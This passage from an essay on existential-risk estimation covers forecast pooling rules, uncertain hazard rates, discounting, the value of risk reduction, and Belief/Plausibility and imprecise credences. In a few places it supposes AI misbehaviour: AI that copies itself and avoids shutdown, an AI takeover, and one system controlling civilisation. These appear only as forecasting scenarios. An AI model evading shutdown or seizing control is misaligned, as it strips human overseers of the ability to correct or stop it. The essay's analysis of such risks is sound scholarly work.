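Counting opinions can also count the same evidence several times, because people who repeat a guess add no evidence to it. Aird warns that many of the people in his database had seen each other's estimates. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal describes how a prominent thinker's guess of 5% could become the moderate position in a community merely because everyone had heard it.

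### Linear and logarithmic pooling

A reader who cannot reconstruct the evidence behind the answers may fall back on a fixed rule for combining them. *Linear pooling* takes the weighted arithmetic mean of the probabilities. *Logarithmic pooling* raises each person's probability for an outcome to the power of that person's weight, multiplies the results for each outcome, and rescales the products so that they sum to 1. When the only outcomes are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", this is equivalent to taking the weighted geometric mean of the odds, which Bates used for a different purpose.

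With equal weights, the linear pool of 0.1% and 25% is 12.55%. The odds are about 0.001 and 0.333. The square root of their product is 0.0183, so the logarithmic pool is about 1.8%, one seventh of the linear pool.

The main formal argument for logarithmic pooling is that it has a property called *external Bayesianity*. Suppose everyone receives the same new evidence and agrees how probable it was under each outcome. A rule is externally Bayesian if pooling the opinions and then updating on the evidence always gives the same result as updating each opinion and then pooling. If the evidence multiplies everyone's odds by L, and the weights sum to 1, then

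(Lo₁)^w₁ × (Lo₂)^w₂ = L × o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂,

so the order makes no difference. It does make a difference for a linear pool with fixed weights. Take evidence that is ten times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise.

| Rule | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, equal weights | 58.9% | 39.0% |
| Logarithmic, equal weights | 15.4% | 15.4% |

A committee's conclusion should not depend on whether it meets before or after reading the news. Under linear pooling, it does so here only because the weights were kept fixed, which the law of total probability gives no reason to do. If the weights are credences in rival models, the evidence should change them too. The evidence was 3.25/1.009, or about 3.2, times as probable on the concerned forecaster's model as on the sceptic's, so her weight should rise from 50% to 76%. With the new weights, the average of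 the updated forecasts is 58.9%, the same as the result of averaging first and then updating.

The condition that people agree about the evidence is also hard to meet. In the FRI study, median answers imply that learning that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown would multiply the sceptics' odds of catastrophe by about 9 and the concerned group's by about 1.1. These factors are rough because the medians come from different people. External Bayesianity does not apply when people interpret evidence this differently.

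Logarithmic pooling has its own defect, which is more serious for anyone who works with scenarios: the pooled probability of catastrophe can change when catastrophe is split into scenarios. Suppose two people both give catastrophe a probability of 20%. One puts 19% on an AI takeover and 1% on human misuse of AI, and the other does the reverse. Pooling their overall probabilities of catastrophe gives 20%. Pooling the three outcomes (takeover, misuse and no catastrophe) gives takeover and misuse 4.9% each, for a total of 9.8%, about half as much, because the two people disagree about the cause. Linear pooling gives 20% either way, because it doesn't matter whether the scenario probabilities are added before or after averaging.

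The logarithmic pool is also more sensitive than the linear pool to very small probabilities. Replacing the sceptic's 0.1% with the lowest answer in the study, one in a billion, lowers the linear pool only slightly, to 12.5%, but lowers the logarithmic pool to about 0.002%. Defenders of the logarithmic pool can reply that people who report extreme odds may have strong evidence, which an arithmetic mean ignores. This is persuasive if those people can tell one in a thousand from one in a billion, but nobody has a track record showing that they can do so for human extinction.

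### Which rule is more accurate?

When the penalty is squared error, the linear pool's penalty is never larger than the average penalty of the forecasters in it, whatever happens. Logarithmic pooling has no such guarantee.

| Forecast | Penalty if catastrophe happens | Penalty if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the penalties for 0.1% and 25% | 0.780 | 0.031 |
| Linear pool, 12.55% | 0.765 | 0.016 |
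| Logarithmic pool, 1.8% | 0.964 | 0.0003 |

The logarithmic pool does much better than the linear pool if there is no catastrophe and much worse if there is. The linear pool has the lower expected penalty for a person whose own credence in catastrophe is above 7.2%, halfway between the two pools' probabilities. She therefore needs an opinion about the risk before she can use expected accuracy to choose between the pools.

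The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI. Experts had given probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the results that language models went on to achieve on three tests, and superforecasters had given 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%.

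Equal-weight linear pools of these numbers would have been 15.4%, 16.1% and 31.8%. Logarithmic pools would have been 14.3%, 13.9% and 30.6%, so the linear pool would have been slightly more accurate each time. This is hardly evidence for linear pooling, because the linear pool of two unequal probabilities below 50% is always higher than the logarithmic pool, and so is more accurate whenever the event happens. The three tests also measured much the same trend, and the forecasts were far closer together than 0.1% and 25%.

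The same results are a modest reason to give the experts more weight on short-range questions about AI, and a weaker reason to do so on extinction by 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, point out that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term substitutes are hard to find.

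If a person deciding what to believe regards the forecasters as holding rival models, linear pooling with her own weights is the better starting point, and it gives her an overall probability in the usual sense. Logarithmic pooling is more attractive for a committee that wants fixed weights and agrees on how to interpret new evidence.

### Whose opinion is the average?

At the start of the FRI study, the most worried sceptic forecast 3% and the least worried member of the concerned group forecast 4%. The median of all 22 forecasts was therefore 3.5%, which nobody had forecast. The mean was about 14.5%. Both figures depend on FRI's decision to recruit equal numbers from each side, so neither measures what informed people in general believe.

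The mean and median often differ in surveys of this kind, and a headline could honestly report either. According to Aird, users of the forecasting site Metaculus in July 2019 gave human extinction by 2100 a median probability of 1% and a mean of 8%.

A group's medians can also be inconsistent with each other even if each person's answers are consistent. On a question about whether evidence of misalignment would appear by 2030, the concerned group's medians were a 40% chance of "yes", a 20% risk of catastrophe after a "yes" and a 12% risk after a "no". By the law of total probability, these imply an overall risk of 15.2%, but the group's median was 25% at the start of the study and 20% at the end. FRI had calculated each participant's risk after a "no" from that person's other answers. The mismatch therefore need not be anyone's mistake, since the medians can come from different people.

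Readers can also easily mistake disagreement among forecasters for each forecaster's uncertainty. One reader of the tournament results was surprised that the 95% confidence intervals for extinction risk were so narrow, with upper limits only two to five times the lower ones. Another reader explained that the intervals were for the group's median forecast and did not reflect how unsure each forecaster was. A larger sample would narrow such an interval even if nobody learned anything about extinction.

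The two forecasters who agreed about the conditional risks but not about the weights show how disagreement between forecasters differs from uncertainty about scenarios. Their answers of 25% and 0.1% have a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. For a reader who gives the hard scenario a weight of 25.1%, the conditional risks of 50% and zero have a standard deviation of about 22 points. If both forecasters had answered 12.55%, they would have agreed, but the reader could have been just as uncertain about which scenario was actual.

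Some of the variation between answers may not reflect beliefs about the world. Aird quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who said of his own estimates, "If you asked me a second time you'll get all different numbers." FRI also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median probability of extinction by 2100 was 5% when they answered in percentages. In a follow-up, FRI gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million. titotal takes this as a sign that at least one set of answers was wrong by many orders of magnitude. An FRI employee thought that experts and superforecasters would be less sensitive to the format. That is plausible, but the tournament had not tested it. Pooling does not resolve the inconsistency. With equal weights, the linear pool of the two medians is 2.5%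 and the logarithmic pool is about 1 in 17,000, although both medians came from the same sample.

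## Survival over many centuries when the rate of risk is unknown

A forecast of extinction by 2100 covers less than a century, but humanity's prospects also depend on what happens afterwards. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which he discussed in 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six. If the risk stayed at one in six in every later century, humanity could expect to last about six centuries, and its chance of lasting a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species, would be about 1 in 10⁷⁹². Hardly anyone could justify that much confidence in a claim about the distant future. Ord's estimate doesn't imply it, because someone can put this century's risk at one in six without being sure that the risk will stay at that level.

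### Averaging the chances of survival

The *hazard rate* is the probability of catastrophe in a period, given survival up to its start. If the rate is r in every century, the chance of surviving n centuries is (1 − r)ⁿ. Someone who doesn't know the rate can treat each possible rate as a scenario. With Q for the actual rate, the law of total probability gives

P(survive n centuries) = w₁(1 − r₁)ⁿ + w₂(1 − r₂)ⁿ + … = E[(1 − Q)ⁿ].

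It is tempting to average the rates first and then calculate (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the average rate. That gives too low an answer for any period longer than one century. The reason is *Jensen's inequality*, a theorem about convex curves, which are curves that bend upwards, so that a straight line between any two points on the curve never passes below it. For such a curve, the average of the heights at several points is at least the height at the average point. The curve (1 − r)ⁿ is convex, so

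E[(1 − Q)ⁿ] ≥ (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose a person thinks the risk is either 0.1% in every century or one third in every century, and gives each possibility a credence of 1/2. Her average risk for this century is 16.7%, which agrees with Ord's estimate. Over longer periods, her chance of survival is much higher than it would be if the risk were 16.7% in every century.

| Centuries survived | Chance of surviving this long | The same at a constant 16.7% | Her risk for the next century |
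|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 16.7% |
| 1 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 13.4% |
| 2 | 72.1% | 69.4% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 56.3% | 40.1% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 50.4% | 16.1% | 0.67% |
| 20 | 49.0% | 2.6% | 0.11% |
| 100 | 45.2% | 1 in 88 million | 0.10% |

The expected time to catastrophe at a constant rate r is 1/r centuries. That is 1,000 centuries in her safe scenario and 3 in her dangerous one, so her expected time is about 500 centuries rather than the six she would get from her average rate. Nearly all of that time comes from the safe scenario, and there is still about an even chance that the catastrophe comes within eleven centuries.

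The estimate of this century's risk hardly constrains the expected time until catastrophe. If the rate in the safe scenario were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, this century's risk would still be 16.7%, but the expected time would rise to about 5,000 centuries. If the rate were zero, the expected time would be infinite, however unlikely that scenario was. The chance of survival has firmer limits. If someone puts this century's risk at one in six and believes the rate is constant over time, the lowest chance of surviving ten centuries is 16%, which applies if she is certain of the rate. The highest is 83%, which applies if she thinks there is a one in six chance that catastrophe is certain this century and that otherwise it will never happen.

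All this depends on the same unknown rate applying in every century. Suppose instead that a fair coin toss at the start of each century decided whether that century's risk was 0.1% or one third. She would be just as unsure about any single century, but her chance of surviving ten would be only 16%, because she would learn nothing about the next century's risk from surviving the current one.

### A risk that falls only on paper

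The last column of the table falls even though the rate is constant in both scenarios. The chance of getting through one century is 0.999 in the safe scenario and 0.667 in the dangerous one, so surviving it would lower her credence in the dangerous scenario from 50% to 40%. Her risk for the second century is then 0.6 × 0.001 + 0.4 × 0.333, or 13.4%. (She can calculate this conditional probability today, so the selection effect that weakens arguments from past survival doesn't arise.)

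The size of the fall depends on the spread. If h is her risk for one century and Var(Q) is the variance of the possible rates under her current weights, her risk for the next century, given survival, is

h − Var(Q) / (1 − h).

Here the variance is 0.0276, so the risk falls from 0.167 to 0.167 − 0.0276/0.833 = 0.134. The risk stops falling once she is certain of the rate, because the variance is then zero.

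The same effect occurs in hard drives. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) explains that if several drive models have constant but different failure rates, the failure rate of the whole fleet falls over time because the weaker models fail first. The fleet appears to become more reliable after many early failures, although no individual drive does. The weights in a fleet are the proportions of each kind of drive, but humanity is a single case, so the weights are credences, and a person's estimate of the risk can fall without the world becoming any safer.

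The same work contrasts mixtures with *competing risks*, where every drive is exposed to several causes of failure. If the causes are independent, the chances of surviving them multiply. Someone who believes that humanity faces both a one-third risk and a separate, independent 0.1% risk in every century should put its chance of surviving each century at 0.667 × 0.999, or 66.6%. She should average the chances of survival only if she doesn't know which of the two rates is correct.

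### Weitzman's lowest discount rate

Economists reached a similar result about discounting. They usually discount future benefits at a annual rate r, so a dollar in t years is worth e^(−rt) dollars today. At constant rates of a few percent, events several centuries away hardly count. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, showed that they count for more when the future rate is uncertain.

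He imagined several scenarios, each with a probability and its own interest rate. He argued mainly that we should average the discount factors, e^(−rt), rather than the rates. Suppose the rate will be either 1% or 5% forever, with equal probability. A million dollars due in 100 years is then worth either $368,000 or $6,700 today, an average of $187,000. Discounting at the average rate of 3% would give only $50,000. The $187,000 average corresponds to a constant rate of about 1.7%, which falls to 1.2% for a payment due in 300 years.

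In Weitzman's proof, the effective rate at time t is a weighted average of the scenarios' rates, and each scenario's weight is its probability multiplied by its discount factor. The weight of a 5% scenario relative to that of a 1% scenario shrinks in proportion to e^(−0.04t), which goes to zero as t grows. The effective rate therefore approaches the lowest possible rate. When the rate in each scenario is constant, the effective rate falls at a speed equal to the weighted variance of the rates, much as the risk does in the survival example. If we replace the discount factors with chances of survival, the interest rates become hazard rates and the argument is otherwise the same.

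Scenarios with high rates of risk still lower the chance of long-term survival. A comment on *The discount rate is not zero* describes the result as a constant penalty instead of exponential decay, because these scenarios soon drop out of the calculation. In the survival example, the dangerous scenario reduces the chance of survival by about half within ten centuries. After that, the chance declines by only about 0.1% per century.

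*Extinction risk and longtermism* applies this to a discount rate that represents the risk of extinction. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, discounted the future by 0.1% a year because humanity might go extinct. If that rate stayed constant, humanity would have less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought the 0.1% rate was at least ten times too high. If we give equal weight to rates of 0.1% and 0.01%, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18%. Using the average of the two rates instead would give a chance of 0.4%.

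Weitzman's result was controversial when applied to money. The economist Christian Gollier pointed out that averaging the future value of an investment, instead of the present value of a future payment, gives the opposite conclusion. A dollar invested for 100 years at 1% or 5% grows to $2.70 or $148, and the average of about $76 corresponds to a rate of 4.3%. With this method, the effective rate rises over time towards the highest possible rate. Freeman (2010) defended Weitzman by proving that Gollier's method can lead a planner to reject projects that would increase expected utility. This dispute doesn't affect the hazard-rate version, because that version averages probabilities of a single event, survival to a given date.

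### What is it worth to reduce the risk?

Thorstad (2023) argues in *High risk, low reward* that a high risk of extinction tends to lower the value of reducing that risk, because it means humanity probably has little future left to save. People who think the risk is high often conclude instead that reducing it is enormously valuable.

His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, gives every century the same value, v, and the same risk, r, and treats every catastrophe as extinction. Surviving this century is then worth v now and v(1 − r)/r in expected later value, which add up to v/r. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by fr. Its value is therefore

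fr × v/r = fv.

The risk cancels out, so halving a risk of 20% is worth exactly as much as halving a risk of 2%. Even removing this century's risk completely is worth only v, the value of one extra century. If the action cuts the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is higher. A cut of one percentage point is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 2%.

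The usual reply is that nobody should be certain of a high constant rate. According to *x-risk agnosticism*, we should spread our credence over several possibilities, including some in which the risk eventually falls to a sustainably low level. These scenarios account for most of the expected future even if they are improbable. In the example with two constant rates, the safe scenario accounts for 99.8% of the expected future centuries.

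A long expected future doesn't always make reducing the risk now more valuable. The table applies Thorstad's assumptions within each scenario to compare four beliefs that all put this century's risk at about one in six.

| Belief about the rate | Expected future | Value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth | Value of cutting every century's risk by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in six forever | 5v | 0.1v | 0.7v |
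| 0.1% forever or one third forever, with equal credence | 500v | 0.1v | 56v |
| One in six this century, then 0.1% | 833v | 17v | 111v |
| 10% credence in the third row, 90% in the first | 88v | 1.8v | 12v |

Uncertainty between two constant rates makes the expected future a hundred times longer, but the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth is still 0.1v. The action removes a lot of risk in the dangerous scenario, where humanity probably won't last long anyway, but only a hundredth of a percentage point in the safe scenario, where there is a long future to protect. Thorstad's conclusion about this kind of action therefore still holds under this uncertainty.

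The reply is stronger against other parts of his argument. An action that lowers the risk in every century by a tenth is worth about 80 times as much in the second row as in the first, and so is removing a danger that is equally large in both scenarios. Ord estimates that natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes contribute about 1 in 10,000 to the risk over the next century. Removing that much risk this century would be worth 0.0006v if the rate were known to be one in six, and 0.05v in the mixture.

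The answer also changes if the value of each century grows. Thorstad considers a model in which this value increases with the square of the century's number, so the tenth century from now is worth 100 times as much as this one. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth 4.5v if the rate is 20%, but about 5 million v if it is 0.02%. He concludes that pessimism reduces the value of the cut, but in this model that conclusion requires near certainty that the rate is high. Someone with 99% credence in the higher rate and 1% in the lower one is still pessimistic about this century, since she puts its risk at 19.8%, yet by her estimate the cut is worth about 50,000v. Thorstad's objection to the growth assumption is stronger, because demographers expect the world's population to shrink in the long run.

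Tarsney's *Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* studies this dependence on low rates by comparing $1 million spent on making humanity's survival more likely with a good short-term use of the same money. It assumes that humanity later spreads through space. The rate r is the annual rate of events that would cancel the benefit, including the rise of another civilisation that would have replaced ours had ours died out. If r is 0.01% a year, reducing the risk does about 11 times as much good as the short-term option. If r is 0.001% a year, it does about 111,000 times as much. A 1% credence in the lower rate therefore makes reducing the risk more than 1,000 times as good in expectation, even if the other 99% contributes nothing.

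In the published version, *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, the two options break even at a rate of about 0.0135% a year, or 1.3% per century. A constant risk of one in six per century is far above this. Tarsney concludes that the case for trying to influence the far future looks robust for someone who simply maximizes expected value, but that on some plausible views it depends on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs. Estimating the hazard rate can't settle whether to act on such probabilities, because that is a question about how to make decisions.

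### When the rate really falls

The third row of the table has the highest values because the risk there is high when the action takes place and low afterwards. Uncertainty about a constant rate cannot produce this pattern. Tarsney draws the same distinction. Learning that a fixed rate is probably low makes the estimated risk decline as the centuries pass, but it does not produce a sudden drop like the one that might follow the settlement of other star systems.

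Over two centuries, known variation in risk over time makes survival less likely than the average rate suggests, while uncertainty about a constant rate makes it more likely. With a risk of 16.7% in each century, the chance of surviving both is 69.4%. If one century is known to have a risk of one third and the other a risk of 0.1%, the average risk is the same, but the chance of surviving both falls to 66.6%, because the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. If both centuries have the same unknown rate, equally likely to be one third or 0.1%, the chance is 72.1%.

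The *time of perils* hypothesis, named after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan, is the claim that risk is unusually high now but will soon be much lower. Thorstad accepts that this could make reducing the risk extremely valuable, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. With a risk of 20% per century during the dangerous period and 0.1% afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16v if the period lasts two centuries. If the period lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth only 0.4v, because humanity would probably die out before reaching safety.

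The rate of risk may actually fall over time because some dangers may come only once. *Extinction risk and longtermism* contrasts nuclear war, which remains possible for as long as the weapons exist, with the arrival of superintelligent AI, which might kill everyone but might pose little further danger if people survived it. Treating the second kind of danger as a constant rate overstates the long-run risk. Individual risks also change separately. In a later lecture, *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that the risk from climate change was decreasing but that the risk of nuclear war had increased.

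Thorstad finds other reasons to expect the risk to fall weak. Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but these make up very little of Ord's one-in-six estimate, and a few colonists on Mars might not be safe from a hostile AI or an engineered disease. The economic researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner built a model in which richer societies value extra consumption less and so spend more on safety, until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the risk in this model comes from consumption, whereas people who fear extinction mostly attribute it to new technology. Safety research can also create dangers, since the technology for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could be used to direct them towards it.

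These objections are good reasons not to assume that the rate of risk will fall, but they don't justify giving a fall a probability near zero. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests that we could reasonably give a probability of 5% or 10% to something securing humanity's long-term survival. In the last row of the table, a 10% credence in a fall to 0.1% after this century makes a one-off cut in risk almost 18 times as valuable as it would be if the rate were certain to stay at one in six. This multiple depends on how far the rate falls and for how long. A fall to 1% instead would make the cut less than three times as valuable, and a fall that reversed after a few centuries would add even less.

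Thorstad sets aside the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of one system able to manage every other risk. He says the question is too large for a single paper. But AI accounts for much of the risk in estimates like Ord's, so the later hazard rate probably depends most on whether the danger from AI would pass or persist.

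## A die with unseen faces: the case against a single number

Giving each scenario a weight turns any list of scenarios into one overall probability, but there is often little evidence for the weights. Nobody can show that the chance of humanity reaching a lasting state of low risk is 10% rather than 3%, although the value of preventing a catastrophe today depends heavily on that figure. Some critics conclude that, with so little evidence, giving a single number implies more knowledge than anyone has.

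Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates the complaint with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its faces. One has a star and two are blank, and each of the other three could be either. Lohn, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, separates three quantities that people tend to confuse:

- *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for a star. One face in six certainly has a star, so Belief is 1/6.
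- *Plausibility* is what remains after subtracting the evidence against a star. Two faces are certainly blank, so Plausibility is 4/6.
- *Probability* is an estimate of how likely a star is. One of the three visible faces has a star, so a reasonable estimate is 1/3.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility is 3/6, the share of faces she has not seen. If she saw them all, the three quantities would be equal. Lohn argues that probability suits the randomness of the roll but not ignorance of the faces, and that uncertainty about existential risk from AI is mostly ignorance.

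### What the hidden faces might show

The estimate of 1/3 is itself an average over scenarios. The hidden faces have zero, one, two or three stars, so the probability of rolling a star is 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6. To get 1/3, she has to assume that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones, but other assumptions are just as easy to state.

| Assumption | No hidden stars | One | Two | Three | Probability of a star |
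|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each hidden face has a 1/3 chance of a star | 30% | 44% | 22% | 4% | 1/3 |
| Every total from 0 to 6 was equally likely before she looked | 29% | 34% | 26% | 11% | 11/30 |
| Every number of hidden stars is equally likely now | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 5/12 |

The range from 1/6 to 4/6 is the same in every row because it depends only on the visible faces. The single number depends on the weights, and different weights could put it anywhere in that range.

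This is a good reason to report the range as well as the number. But a person who has to bet on the next roll needs a single number, which the range doesn't give her. For an existential catastrophe, the range may also be too wide to be useful. If nobody can prove that a danger is real or rule it out, Belief is close to 0 and Plausibility is close to 1.

### Several meanings of 25%

Lohn suggests replacing a probability with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. He applies this to the concerned participants' median estimate of 25% in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of disagreement about AI. The table's last two columns show two ways to turn the three numbers back into a probability.

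| [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | C / (C + N) | C + I/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 1/6 | 4/6 | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 | 0.499 |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.625 |

Someone who says 25% might have all the relevant evidence and think it mostly favours safety, as in the second row. She might have almost no evidence, as in the third, or she might have some evidence for catastrophe and none against it, as in the last. A policymaker would want to know which of these she means. Lohn also shows that the sceptics and the concerned group could have the same Belief in catastrophe. Under his formula, a sceptic with [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] has a probability of 0.1%, and a concerned forecaster with [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] has a probability of 25%. They disagree only about the strength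 of the evidence against catastrophe and how much they don't know.

His formula for the probability is C / (C + N), which leaves out I. It gives the expected 1/3 for the die but 1 for the last row. Someone with modest evidence for catastrophe, none against it and a great deal of ignorance would have to be certain of catastrophe. So would someone with [0.001, 0, 0.999]. For someone with no evidence at all, the formula divides zero by zero.

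A footnote in the brief says that ignorance is effectively a uniform prior of 0.5. The natural way to apply this is to split the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, as in the final column. This gives a sensible 0.625 in the last row, but the value for the die is no longer 1/3. If there is any ignorance, the two methods agree only when C equals N.

Belief and Plausibility need no such conversion, so this problem does not affect them, but it does affect some of Lohn's examples. The person in the third row has a probability of 25% only if she assumes that the missing 99.6% of her evidence would divide in the same proportions as the 0.4% she has. This is the same kind of assumption as that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones.

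### Dempster's rule and Yager's rule

Belief and Plausibility come from a theory of evidence that the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed. Lohn uses characters from a detective board game to introduce the theory's rules for combining sources. Mrs Peacock, a witness who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Her accusation supports a Belief of 0.8 in his guilt but no Belief in his innocence, because an unreliable witness can still be right. Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum.

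If there was only one killer, the witnesses cannot both be reliable. If their reliability is independent, the chance that only Mrs Peacock is reliable is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20. The chance that only Miss Scarlett is reliable is 0.15, and the chance that neither is reliable is 0.05. The remaining 0.60 is assigned to the impossible case in which both are reliable, and measures the *conflict* between them. *Dempster's rule* discards the conflict and scales up the rest, which gives a Belief of 0.50 in Mustard's guilt. *Yager's rule* treats the conflict as ignorance and leaves the Belief at 0.20.

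Lohn then considers two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. The analyst has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean.

| Treatment of the remainder | Dempster's rule: Belief | Plausibility | Yager's rule: Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ignorance | 0.32 | 1 | 0.32 | 1 |
| All certainty that there will be no catastrophe | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| The same, but each expert is only 30% reliable | 0.078 | 0.58 | 0.076 | 0.59 |

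The treatment of the remainder affects Belief far more than the choice of rule does. That supports his practical recommendation to also ask experts how strong the evidence is that an event will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

Combining opinions with Dempster's rule also implicitly assumes a starting credence of 50% when the experts admit no ignorance, as in the second row. The rule gives 4.2% there, which is what a Bayesian would get from two people with independent evidence who had both started at 50%. If they had both started at 10%, their combined evidence would support 28%.

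Lohn admits that the rules can produce paradoxes, and cites the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. In Zadeh's best-known example, one doctor is 99% certain that a patient has meningitis and thinks there is a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Another is 99% certain of concussion and also puts the chance of a tumour at 1%. Dempster's rule discards everything they disagree about, so the result is that the patient certainly has a tumour. Yager's rule gives a tumour a Belief of 0.0001 and assigns everything else to ignorance, which is more sensible but gives little guidance on the diagnosis.

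Lohn lists other limits. When sources conflict, Belief and Plausibility are not always lower and upper bounds on the probability. Experts may find them as hard to estimate as probabilities, and have had less practice at estimating them. Lohn wants people to describe risks more clearly. He does not claim that Belief and Plausibility are more accurate than probabilities, and he accepts that probability may sometimes be the best tool.

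### Credences as ranges

Many philosophers keep the probability axioms but give up the single number. An *imprecise credence* is a belief state represented by a set of probability functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have precise and coherent credences. When a person with an imprecise credence learns something, every member updates in the usual way. Her credence in a claim is often summarised as the range from the lowest credence on the committee to the highest.

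For the invented technology with mild, middling and severe scenarios, the assessor might refuse to settle on one weight for the severe scenario. She might instead allow any weight from 0.05 to 0.2, keeping the middling weight fixed and adjusting the mild weight so that the three sum to 1. The law of total probability still gives an overall probability of catastrophe for each set of weights, and these range from 0.077 to 0.195. But she has no basis for choosing one set over another.

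The philosopher James Joyce thinks that even an ideal reasoner should have a range of probabilities when the evidence is ambiguous or incomplete. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) quotes him as calling imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence". Elga's own example is a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It seems silly to have a credence of exactly 54% that the next object will be toothpaste, and more computing power wouldn't make that precision more reasonable.

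Joyce's view is in tension with his other work, in which he defends the probability axioms by appealing to accuracy. Squared error is *strictly proper*, meaning that a person expects her own credence to receive a lower penalty than any other. In *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016) argue that Joyce cannot hold both positions, because a theorem shows that no strictly proper rule exists for imprecise credences. Carr (2019) points out that precise credences have elegant and well-understood theories of how they should fit together, change with evidence and guide preferences. Supporters of ranges have to replace all of these theories.

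### Ellsberg's urn

People often choose as if they had ranges of probability. In a problem that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, an urn contains 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one marble, and there are four possible bets.

| Bet | Wins if the marble is | Lowest probability of winning | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
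| II | blue | 0 | 2/3 |
| III | red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| IV | blue or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer I to II and also prefer IV to III. No precise credences can justify both preferences. If r, b and y are a person's probabilities for red, blue and yellow, the first preference requires r > b, and the second requires b + y > r + y and therefore b > r. Someone who averages over the possible numbers of blue marbles with symmetrical weights gives each colour a probability of 1/3, and so is indifferent between I and II and between III and IV.

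The choices make sense for a person who judges each bet by its lowest probability of winning, but that doesn't show that they are rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports another explanation, that people suspect a trick. In ordinary life, someone who offers a bet often knows more than the person who takes it, so it is sensible to avoid bets whose odds the other side could have manipulated. Some experiments also suggest that the pattern is rarer than economists used to think.

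A person who judges by the worst case would treat every danger as if its probability were at the top of her range. This is awkward for catastrophes, because the less she knew about a danger, the more she would sacrifice to prevent it, even if most of her committee thought it negligible.

### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that no acceptable rule connects ranges to choices. Suppose a person's credence in some claim H runs from 10% to 80%, she cares only about money, and she knows that she will be offered two bets in quick succession:

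- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5, so refusing both is irrational. A person with a precise credence would always take at least one, because A is attractive below 60% and B above 40%. But for the person with a range, the expected value of A runs from −$5 to $12.50, and that of B from −$7.50 to $10. Most rules that philosophers and economists have proposed treat each bet as optional in such a case, so they allow her to refuse both and forgo a sure $5.

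A stricter rule could require her to bet according to the midpoint of her range, 45%. She would then take at least one of the bets, but she would also have to set a price of exactly $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if H is true. Elga thinks this defeats the purpose of having a range, because evidence too vague to support a credence of exactly 45% is also too vague to support a price of exactly $45.

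Some defenders of ranges accept that a rational person may refuse both bets. Isaac Levi thought that refusing both followed from having no definite opinion, and that nobody is obliged to use the same probability for both choices. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that a person with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, finds an acceptable rule that gives the right answer in Elga's case, but then describes a more complex series of bets that is harder to handle.

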